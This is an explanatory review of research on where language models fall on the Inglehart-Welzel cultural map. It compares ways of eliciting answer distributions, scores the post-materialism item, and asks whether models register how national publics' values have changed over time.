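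Single replies are easy to collect from any chatbot, and they are what a user would see. But estimating a distribution from them takes many replies, since even 100 leave a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points on each share. A larger problem is that the variation among replies comes from the program's random choices, which need not resemble disagreement among people. The replies may also hardly vary. In an experiment on travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that repeated requests to name one place kept producing the same few answers, even at a higher temperature, while a single request for a whole distribution produced about 35 places.

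Instead of sampling, researchers can read the scores from which the program computes its probabilities for the next word or piece of a word (a token). They take the scores z of the tokens that stand for the answer options and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

Suppose the scores for the first choice are 3 for "free speech", 1 for "more say", 1 for "order" and 0 for "prices" (invented figures). These scores give probabilities of 76, 10, 10 and 4 per cent. The post-materialism item also needs a second choice, so the researcher must read the scores again after each possible first answer. If "more say" has a probability of 70 per cent after "free speech", the probability of that pair is 0.76 × 0.70, or 53 per cent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for World Values Survey questions. That procedure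 also averages the probabilities over several paraphrases.

Reading the token probabilities directly removes the sampling error, but it requires access that many companies don't give. Most reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. It also isn't an independent check on repeated sampling, because if a model answers immediately and the temperature is 1, the shares from a very large number of replies will approach the token probabilities. The method is harder to use with a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities of the final answer depend on the reasoning it happened to write. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning before answering narrowed the spread of a model's survey responses.

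The remaining method is to ask the model to state a distribution of answers. Daryani and colleagues asked models to estimate how a population's answers were distributed and give a probability for each option. Their prompt included an example about how often people eat breakfast, with a note that its numbers were arbitrary. They asked each question ten times and averaged the stated probabilities, which vary a little between replies.

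A stated distribution is easy to obtain and requires no access to the program's internal scores. It works very well for a named public, where the researcher wants to estimate what many people think, but is much less suitable for measuring the model's default answers. A model that predicts that 55 per cent of adults would choose two post-materialist goals might pick those goals every time, or never, when asked to choose for itself.

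### Which method is most accurate?

The main comparison comes from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), who had models estimate how particular groups, such as American Democrats or the people of a given country, had answered surveys on politics, values and books. They also tried a form of sampling that takes less compute, in which the model writes thirty answers in a single reply.

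The error measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and equals 0 when they match exactly. Suppose a public is 20 per cent materialist, 60 per cent mixed and 20 per cent post-materialist, while a model's figures are 5, 40 and 55 per cent. The differences are 15, 20 and 35 points, which add up to 70, so the error is 35 points, or 0.35.

| Average error | Stated distribution | Thirty answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
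|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would have produced an error of 0.363. The token probabilities did worse than that, mainly because they put nearly all the weight on one or two answers. They showed the same fault when Meister and colleagues told the model how often a biased coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities did not match the figure in the prompt. The model came much closer when it stated the distribution or wrote out a sequence of flips.

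GPT-4's token probabilities still contained useful information about public opinion, but they were badly overconfident. When Meister and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to spread them out, GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly lower than the error of its thirty-answer replies. The same correction barely helped Llama, whose error fell only to 0.469.

Some of the thirty-answer method's error is sampling noise, since even thirty random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. This makes the advantage of stated distributions over thirty-answer replies less impressive than it looks, but sampling noise cannot explain the failure of the token probabilities.

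These models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated distributions with ones built from many separate replies on nine tasks, and found that the stated ones tended to be more accurate. The main exceptions were models trained specifically on data about human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when its separate replies were pooled and last when it stated a distribution.

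Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used stated distributions for 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries and territories. They chose this method because of Meister and colleagues' results and did not compare it with the others, so their study is not further evidence for it.

Liu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, a better measure of error for ordered answers because it also counts how far along the scale the answers have to move. Total variation treats a shift from materialist to mixed the same as a shift from materialist to post-materialist. In the example above, 15 per cent of people must move from materialist to mixed and 35 per cent from mixed to post-materialist, one step each, which gives a distance of 0.50. Dividing by the maximum distance of 2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment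 score of 0.75.

The same study reports correlations above 0.96 between countries' alignment scores under the original and altered prompts. Daryani and colleagues cite this as evidence that stated distributions hardly depend on the wording of the prompt. But the correlation would still be high if all of a model's stated distributions changed while the same countries remained the closest and the furthest away.

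For a named public, then, a stated distribution works best for most models. This evidence doesn't show which method is best for default answers, because every comparison used human answers as the standard. A researcher who wants to know what users will see should collect single replies, and ideally try more than one method. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on World Values Survey questions with both single-answer and distribution prompts. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often stated distributions and token probabilities disagree about the most likely answer.

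### Scoring the four goals

The post-materialism item is awkward to score because each answer is one of twelve ordered pairs of goals. Two pairs are materialist (order and prices, whichever comes first), two are post-materialist (more say in government and free speech, whichever comes first), and the other eight are mixed.

Daryani and colleagues ask for a probability for every pair. Here is an invented reply, in percentages:

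| First choice | Second: order | Second: prices | Second: more say | Second: free speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | – | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Prices | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| More say | 6 | 3 | – | 25 | 34 |
| Free speech | 12 | 3 | 30 | – | 45 |

The materialist pairs add up to 3 + 2 = 5 per cent and the post-materialist pairs to 25 + 30 = 55 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent for the mixed ones. Each type then receives its usual score:

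(0.05 × 1) + (0.40 × 2) + (0.55 × 3) = 2.5

The balance score is 55 − 5, or +50. If a model's probabilities add up to slightly more than 1, as sometimes happened with this item, researchers divide each by the total before scoring.

A person's index score is always 1 plus the number of post-materialist goals they chose. In the table, 80 per cent of people choose free speech in first or second place and 70 per cent choose more say, so the mean is 1 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.5. A researcher who needs only the mean could therefore ask the model for the share of people who would pick each goal, which is much easier than filling in twelve cells. The pairs are still needed to find out how many people are materialist, mixed or post-materialist.

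Suppose a model's replies followed the probabilities in this table, and a researcher set the temperature to 0 and asked for one answer. The most likely first choice is free speech, followed by giving people more say, so the reply would be "4,2" and the score 3. A single reply can only score 1, 2 or 3, and the average of ten replies can only change in steps of 0.1.

The gap between 2.5 and 3 is large enough to matter on the cultural map. Daryani and colleagues use a simplified version of the map, in which the survival versus self-expression score is the plain average of five standardised answers, including the post-materialism index. That index has a standard deviation of 0.623 among survey respondents, so a half-point difference is 0.80 standard deviations and shifts the average by a fifth of that, or 0.16. The choice of method alone would therefore move the score by nearly half the standard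 deviation of the 40 countries they studied on this dimension (0.34).

### Studies that dropped or changed the item

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022), among the earliest research on models' values, studied models that fill in gaps in a text. The researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as one about the importance of having enough time for home life, and compared the probabilities the models gave to "important" and "unimportant". They excluded the post-materialism questions because they saw no straightforward way to convert them "without loss of information".

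A ranking of four goals is hard to fit into a single fill-in-the-blank question. A researcher could split it into six pairwise comparisons, for instance by asking whether free speech is "more" or "less" important than fighting rising prices. That would keep the trade-off between goals, but the six answers might contradict one another, and there would be no human data in the same form.

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, reused the converted questions and wrote that the missing ones "could not be converted", a stronger claim than the original. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, put questions directly to newer models without converting them, but all 94 questions they selected used rating scales, and their eleven categories did not include the post-materialism index. The agreement or disagreement with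 national surveys that these studies report is therefore not evidence about post-materialism in particular.

Changing the item can be more misleading than dropping it, because the results are still reported under the old name. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained models to represent eight countries and placed them on the cultural map beside the real publics. In their list of ten questions, the post-materialism item reads "Are you a materialist, a post-materialist or mixed?" The prompt contains an assigned age, sex, marital status, education and social class, and an instruction to select a number from the given options, but it does not include the four goals.

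If the models received the item as listed, they chose a label for themselves, whereas the people in the survey ranked goals and never saw the labels. The two tasks can easily give different results. A poor pensioner whose choice of goals makes her a materialist would probably reject the word because of its everyday meaning. The label also sounds like a criticism, which gives respondents a reason to avoid it. Offering "mixed" as an option lets respondents easily avoid choosing between the other two labels, while the real index classifies people as mixed only if they choose one goal of each type.

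Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Inglehart's theory. A model told to answer as an affluent, college-educated person could therefore pick "post-materialist" simply because textbooks associate the word with such people. That answer would show that the model can reproduce the theory, but not which goals it ranks highest when it has to give some up.

The same list also includes trust twice and omits respect for authority, which is one of the ten questions behind the map. It replaces the interviewers' question about which qualities children should learn with an instruction to "rate your level of autonomy". A model's position calculated from these answers is not directly comparable with that of a public that answered the original questions.

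## Where do language models fall on the map, and does naming a country move them?

When a prompt names no country, almost every model that researchers have placed on the cultural map falls on the self-expression side, usually close to publics in northern or western Europe. Naming a country generally brings the answers closer to those of that country's public, but they seldom match fully, and for a few countries the match gets much worse. These positions are limited evidence about post-materialism because they don't show how a model answered the post-materialism item.

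### Five GPT models among 107 publics

Tao and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They put the map's ten questions, in English, to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, first without naming a country and then for each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-3 received only one of their ten wordings, because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the others. Their measure of bias was the straight-line distance on the map between a model and a public. (Whether a lean in some direction is a fault is a separate question.)

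GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, gave default answers that put it closest to Finland (0.20 map units away), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. All of them were furthest from Jordan.

All five models leaned clearly towards self-expression, but they varied on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave fairly secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. The evidence that models have "Western values" is therefore stronger for tolerance and trust than for religion and authority.

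Naming a country moved GPT-4o's answers closer to those of the local public for 71 per cent of countries and territories. The mean distance across all countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

Someone who knew nothing about any country and always guessed the middle of the map might get nearly as close, on average, as GPT-4o's 1.57, or even closer. GPT-4o's default position was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so those two publics must be about 4 units apart. A point halfway between them would be about 2 units from each, and probably closer to many of the others. Tao and colleagues compared the prompted answers only with the model's own default, which is easy to improve on because it is far from most of the world.

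### What happened to Finland

For some publics, naming the country made GPT-4o's answers much less accurate. These were the five largest increases in distance:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

The answers started only 0.20 from Finland, so they could hardly get closer, and almost any change would look like a deterioration. But to end up 2.43 away, they must have moved at least 2.2 units, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan.

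GPT-4o's default answers resembled the Finnish averages, but its answers were quite different when the prompt asked it to answer as a Finn. This reversal suggests that the original match was a coincidence rather than the result of an accurate representation of Finns.

Tao and colleagues do not explain why. The model may have answered as a caricature of a tolerant, secular northern European. The scoring could produce the same error even without a caricature. Suppose 55 per cent of a public gives the highest mark, 10, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, and the others average 5. The survey mean is 7.75, but a model that correctly picks the most common answer will reply 10. Single replies would then place tolerant publics too far towards self-expression. The four European distances each grew by 2.0 to 2.2 units, which would fit a shared overshoot. The distances can't confirm this,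 because they don't show which direction the answers moved.

### Newer models lean the same way

OpenAI has since superseded all five models. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. These models also clustered towards self-expression. The table gives the mean distance from national publics, with Tao and colleagues' results in the first five rows.

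| Model | No country named | Country named | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

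For the last column, Eren and colleagues used software that tries many wordings of the instruction and keeps those that bring the answers closest to the survey results. They tuned the wording on four-fifths of the countries and tested it on the rest. The tuned wording beat the plain "You are a citizen of…" for four of the five models. Compared with its default answers, gpt-oss-120b came 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Much of the average improvement therefore comes from countries far from the default.

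Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed a more recent Google model, Gemma 4, on the map. Its answers as a typical human put it among the Catholic publics of Europe. When they named a country, its answers consistently fell short of that country's position.

Chinese models also lean toward self-expression. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), a replication, found that every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell on the self-expression side, including Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, though the exact positions were often unreliable.

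A test using scenarios also gives little sign that models divide by country of origin. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and gave them to twenty models from American, European, Chinese and Russian developers. Half the scenarios set obedience against emancipative values, and the rest set religious against secular ones. In the obedience scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always ranked first or second for emancipative choices, whatever role the scenario gave it. GPT-5 was always in the bottom quarter, so American models were near both ends of the ranking.

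The scenarios can rank models but cannot place them among human publics, because no people have answered them. The main test also kept the options in a fixed order, and the emancipative or secular choice came second in about nine-tenths of the scenarios whose options the researchers could classify automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more emancipative and secular than it is.

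### What about the post-materialism item?

Most of these studies report where a model falls on the map but not which of the four goals it chose. Tao and colleagues quote one reply to illustrate how they extracted answers. In it, GPT-3.5-turbo, answering as a person in Japan, chose more say in government as its first goal and order as its second, which is a mixed answer. We can't infer the model's default answer from this reply.

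Working backwards from the map isn't possible either. Changing from two materialist goals to two post-materialist ones raises the index by 2 points, or 3.2 standard deviations. Judging by Inglehart and Welzel's published loadings for individuals, the index has a weight of roughly a third in the horizontal score (0.59 divided by about 1.8, the sum of the squared loadings). After the map's usual rescaling, the change shifts the score by 3.2 × 0.33 × 1.81, or about 1.9 map units.

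Nguyen and Ahmad put GPT-4o at 3.66 on the horizontal axis, where scores above zero count as self-expression. Even if it had chosen both post-materialist goals, switching to both materialist ones would only lower its score to about 1.8. A model can therefore be firmly on the self-expression side and still be a materialist on Inglehart's original measure.

Other answers may contribute more to the lean. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, GPT-4o and three other models always gave the most tolerant answer about homosexuality, one of the map's self-expression questions, but the models disagreed most about the post-materialism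 item and abortion.

### Asking in another language

Someone in Cairo may write to a chatbot in Arabic without mentioning Egypt. If the language of a prompt were enough to make a model's answers reflect the values of people who speak it, users would not need to name a country.

Changing the prompt language doesn't seem to reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of people from the matching culture. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked their questions in eleven languages and found that naming a culture improved the match with human answers more than changing the language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) explain that models have local knowledge, but the language alone is often not enough to bring it out. Models often give English-centred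 answers even when writing in another language, but give much more local ones when the prompt supplies the cultural context.

Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models a Russian translation of their scenarios, and ten of them made more emancipative choices than in English. Russians are among the publics most concerned with survival, so Russian wording should have made the models' choices less emancipative if it brought out Russian values. The shifts were small, averaging about 3 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

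Language matters more in some tests. In an earlier study based on Hofstede's dimensions, Didenko and colleagues found that switching languages often changed the answers more than switching models did. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) also found different values in the same model's Chinese and English answers. So switching languages can change a model's answers, but it doesn't reliably move them towards the values of the people who speak the language.

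### Personas built from survey answers

When a prompt names only a country, the model has to infer what people there value. Abels and colleagues gave the model that information directly. They took real respondents' answers to the map's questions and turned each answer into a sentence about the person's values. They then had a model answer other World Values Survey questions as that person, and averaged the results over many such personas.

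This method was tested on ten countries with twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. In most combinations of model and country, it predicted the public's average answers better than naming the country or describing people by age, sex and education. The largest gains were for countries such as Ghana, which other prompts represented poorly. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference.

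The result shows that models can infer some of a person's opinions from others. This is useful for filling gaps in a survey, but someone has to survey Ghana first, since the result doesn't establish that models can accurately describe Ghanaians' values without those answers.

The simulated respondents also agreed with one another too much. Raising the temperature spreads out the answers, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 per cent to scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the post-materialism index, an average of 2.75. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to about 15, 26 and 59 per cent, and the average falls to about 2.4. The model would look less post-materialist only because the temperature changed. Abels and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each probability by exp(βr), where r is the score,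 and choosing β so that the average stays the same.

Personas can move a model almost anywhere on the map. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated 93,312 personas by combining different levels of ten characteristics, including happiness, trust and materialism. By default gpt-oss-20b was secular and self-expressive, but its personas covered a much wider area than the world's countries do. The study's design partly explains this spread, because the characteristics mirror the map's questions, and a persona described as unhappy and distrustful will naturally answer that way. Still, the spread shows that the default lean does not limit what the model can produce.

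All these comparisons treat a public's values as fixed. Daryani and colleagues tested separately whether models register change over time.

### Why do default answers lean towards self-expression?

The most common explanation is that models learn mainly from English text. Kazemi and colleagues offer some support for this. Across 21 country-language pairs, the share of websites in the language accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's. But those were errors in estimating how named publics would answer, not measures of the models' default answers. The languages with the most websites also tend to belong to rich countries, whose publics are closer to the models' default, so the correlation can't show that the amount of text is responsible.

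The Qwen2.5 models were trained on large amounts of Chinese text, yet their answers still leaned towards self-expression. This is evidence against the idea that more Chinese text is enough to produce answers like those of Chinese survey respondents. English text could still explain the lean, because Chinese models are trained on plenty of it too. AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic, might have been a better test, but it refused to answer the question about national pride and so has no position on the map. A direct test would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages, which none of these studies did.

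Human feedback is another possible source of the models' values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that values probably enter during this later training, because the web is too vast for developers to slant deliberately. That argument is weak, because text can be lopsided without anyone intending it. Tao and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, was much more secular than GPT-3, but they called their explanation for the difference speculation. GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression, which suggests that this lean doesn't depend on training with human feedback. However, OpenAI had already tuned the tested version of GPT-3 on replies that human raters liked, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

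One result from PaLM, an older Google model, hints at the opposite. The version Google first described in 2022 had been trained only to predict text. In *Measuring the Machine*, PaLM's answers about having homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. This is only one question, but the result is what we would expect if later training made models more tolerant.

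Researchers could test the role of feedback by comparing the same model before and after it is trained on that feedback. They could also check whether raters tend to choose replies that express self-expression values. This check need not be expensive, because GPT-4o could label the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that GPT-4o can identify which of two replies expresses more of these values with 88 to 91 per cent accuracy in five languages.

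The evidence is mixed on whether developers' values also affect the answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of eight models in which the American models were less collectivist than the Chinese ones. The study of debate statements likewise concludes that models reflect their creators' values, but in its results the Chinese model DeepSeek scored between the American models GPT and Llama on individualism, in both English and Chinese. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found remarkably similar patterns regardless of a model's origin. Developers' nationality seems to matter less than what they have in common.

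Developers' written rules may also affect the lean, but this is still conjecture. A rule about treating everyone with respect might encourage tolerant answers. Tao and colleagues suggested almost the reverse for GPT-4, that rule-based rewards may have reduced biases introduced by human raters. None of these studies compares models trained with and without such rules.

As with Finland, part of a model's distance from human publics may come from comparing single replies with national averages. Abels and colleagues tested this more directly by estimating Gemma 4's average answer, which avoids much of the problem, and that average still fell among European publics. The survey format may therefore exaggerate the lean, but it probably doesn't cause it.

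## Do language models register how a public's values have changed?

Language models register changes in a public's values only in part. Recent models place most countries close to their positions in the latest survey. When prompts name different years, the models' answers usually move in the right general direction, but often not far enough, and most models' answers show little sign of when the change happened. The two main studies do not report whether models register the shift towards post-materialism in particular.

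A model can estimate a public's current values accurately and still miss how they have changed. Suppose a public's balance score rose from −40 in 2000 to 0 in 2020 (invented figures), and a model estimates 0 for both years. A check against the 2020 survey alone would show no error, but anyone who used the model to fill in missing surveys would wrongly conclude that the public's values had not changed.

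Asking a model for only the most common answer can hide a change in opinion, even when the model is right about both years. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 per cent in 1996 to 39 per cent in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) found in *ChronoCulture* that the most common answer stayed the same in 68 per cent of the cases where opinion had shifted. They therefore asked models for the full distribution of answers, as did Daryani and colleagues.

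### Where the models place each country

Daryani and colleagues used four waves of the World Values Survey, with fieldwork from about 1999 to 2023. They chose 40 countries that had taken part in the latest wave and at least two of the others. Fourteen had taken part in all four. Their prompts named no country, a country, or a country and a year. This table gives each model's mean distance from the countries' latest surveyed positions:

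| | No country named | Country named | Country and year named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

These distances are measured on a simplified version of the cultural map, so they are not comparable with those of Tao and colleagues. On this version, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre, so always guessing the centre would give a mean error of 0.40. The default answers were worse than that, but the answers for named countries were much better, so the models clearly had some information about individual countries.

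The error, averaged over the four models, ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also had errors among the five largest. Most of these places' languages have plenty of online text, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain the errors. All the models except Gemini placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units on average.

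Adding the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. That is not surprising, since a prompt without a year already suggests the present.

### How far out of date are the answers?

Daryani and colleagues estimated which period a model's description of a country best fit by comparing its answer to the prompt that gave no year with each survey wave. They left out four countries whose values had barely changed. On average, the closest wave was 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

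These figures probably exaggerate the lag. A lag can't be negative, so errors that place a country closer to an older survey raise the average, and no opposite errors offset them. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about eight years and would select the latest survey 30 per cent of the time. Claude's answers were closest to the latest survey for 36 per cent of countries, GPT's for 42 per cent, and Gemini's and Qwen's for just under 60 per cent, which gives Gemini and Qwen a median lag of zero.

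Saha and colleagues compared one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with chance. Where a question had been asked in exactly two years, the model's undated answer was closer to the newer survey 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Many undated answers may be too imprecise to match to any particular year.

Averages over all the countries are more informative. On average, every model's answers fitted the latest wave best and older waves progressively worse. Gemini's mean distance, for example, was 0.155 for the latest wave and 0.226 for the wave two earlier. Liu and colleagues had also found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest of three waves best, but they checked only countries whose opinions the models already matched well.

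Even the latest wave is several years old, so a model that described the publics of 2026 correctly could look wrong when compared with it. Newer surveys will allow a better test. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, interviewing for its new round began in the first country in December 2025, and other countries followed during 2026.

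### Timing, or just a general trend?

Between the first survey and the last, the models' estimates moved in roughly the right direction for 83 to 92 per cent of the 36 countries, meaning within 90 degrees of the real movement on the map. Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well just by assuming that every country modernises.

Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to separate knowledge of a country's history from that assumption. They compared a model's step between each pair of consecutive surveys with the country's real step over the same years. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 if the steps point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They then shuffled the model's steps between periods and measured the agreement again.

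Suppose a country moved straight towards self-expression between its first and second surveys, then straight towards secular values between its second and third. A model that reproduces both moves in order has an average agreement of 1. If we swap the model's two steps, each is at a right angle to the country's actual move, and the average agreement falls to 0. The average over both orders is 0.5, so the correct order scores 0.5 above it.

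Another model moves the country diagonally, towards both self-expression and secular values, in both periods. Its agreement is 0.71 in either order, so the gap is zero. The model gets the general trend right but contains no information about when each change happened.

| | Agreement, correct order | Agreement, shuffled | Gap, 36 countries | Gap, 14 countries with four surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
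| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.123 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

Across the 36 countries, the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for Gemini and, only just, for Claude. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, it was also distinguishable from zero for GPT. Nine countries lacked usable answers to some of the map's questions, and Iraq's position rests on only eight of the thirteen components. Without those nine countries, only Gemini's gap was still distinguishable from zero. Qwen showed no sign of timing in any version of the test.

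The test provides little evidence about any single country. Three surveys give two steps, which have only two possible orders, so the correct order would score best by chance half the time. With four surveys there are six possible orders, and the chance is one in six. No country could therefore pass the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, however good the model, so all the evidence comes from pooling countries.

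The cosine also does not depend on the size of each step. If a country moved slowly for ten years and then quickly in the same direction, shuffling does not change the result, even for a perfect model. The test can therefore detect whether a model registers when a country changed direction, but not whether it registers when the change sped up or slowed down. This is a serious limitation for Inglehart's theory, because the slowdown among the post-war cohorts was a change of speed.

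### Too little movement, and sometimes too much

In ten countries the surveys show a clear direction of change. For these countries, Daryani and colleagues compared the shift in each model's answers with the shift in the surveys. As a share of the surveyed shift, the median was 45 per cent for Claude, 56 for Gemini, 58 for GPT and 68 for Qwen. Qwen's answers shifted furthest, but their timing had no measurable relation to the timing in the surveys, which is what we would expect from a model that applies the same trend everywhere.

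Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus had hardly changed, with a median movement of 0.097 units. The models moved them too far, by medians of 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to prove much, but both errors made countries' histories look more alike than they were.

A language model that assumes steady modernisation should be least accurate for countries where values shifted back towards materialism. The scarcity hypothesis allows for such reversals, and Inglehart (2016), in *After Postmaterialism*, objected to a critic who had read him as predicting a trend towards post-materialism regardless of conditions.

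Daryani and colleagues identified reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. They tested four models on the six countries, and four of the 24 cases met both criteria: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. In three other cases the path turned sharply enough but was too short. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for example, turned by 150 degrees but covered only 19 per cent of the real distance.

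Even the sharp turns are weak evidence. The models produced seven in 24, and random paths would produce about eight, because two random directions differ by at least 120 degrees a third of the time.

### One question at a time

A position on the map averages several questions, so a model's errors on them can cancel out. Saha and colleagues compared answers to single questions instead. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair gives a public's answers to the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to estimate the distribution of answers in each year. For each model, they dropped the quarter of question-country combinations on which its undated answers were least accurate.

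The results agree with those from the map. Where opinion had shifted, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, and the two estimates were often identical. When they differed, the models captured a median of 38 to 50 per cent of strong shifts and 26 to 40 per cent of the very strongest. Where opinion had been stable, the models still produced a noticeable change about a third of the time.

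Naming the year made the estimates slightly worse on average where opinion had changed little. It helped only with the earlier year, and mainly where opinion had shifted by a very large amount. Saha and colleagues kept the questions on which a model's undated answer was most accurate, which favors undated answers and may explain part of the loss in accuracy. When they kept every question for Llama, naming the earlier year no longer made the estimates worse on average.

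In both studies, each prompt named at most one year, so no model had to compare two years directly. Daryani and colleagues note that a model may contain more historical information than a simple date in the prompt brings out.

### Western publics and the post-materialism item

The 40 countries include six Western ones: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. Only Germany and the Netherlands were also in Inglehart's survey of 1970. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are among the ten countries that moved in a clear direction, where every model understated the change, though the Netherlands moved only just far enough to avoid being classed as stable. The surveys do not show a clear enough path to classify Australia, New Zealand or the United States.

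Language models may register changes in opinion better for Western publics than for most others. On World Values Survey questions where opinion had shifted strongly, Saha and colleagues found that models were accurate about both years in 35 per cent of Western cases, compared with 16 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. Where opinion was stable, accuracy was almost the same in the two regions, at just over 70 per cent. The Western advantage therefore seems to be limited to questions where opinion changed, and even there 35 per cent is low.

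These results don't show whether the models register a rise in post-materialism. Saha and colleagues used only questions whose answers form an ordered scale, which excludes the choice among four goals used to measure post-materialism. Daryani and colleagues included this four-item battery, except for Hong Kong, but it makes up only a fifth of the survival versus self-expression score. Even the 26-point jump in Germany's balance score after 2013 would move the country by only 0.08 units (0.26 ÷ 0.623 ÷ 5), about half of Gemini's typical error, so a model could miss the whole jump and still place Germany fairly well.

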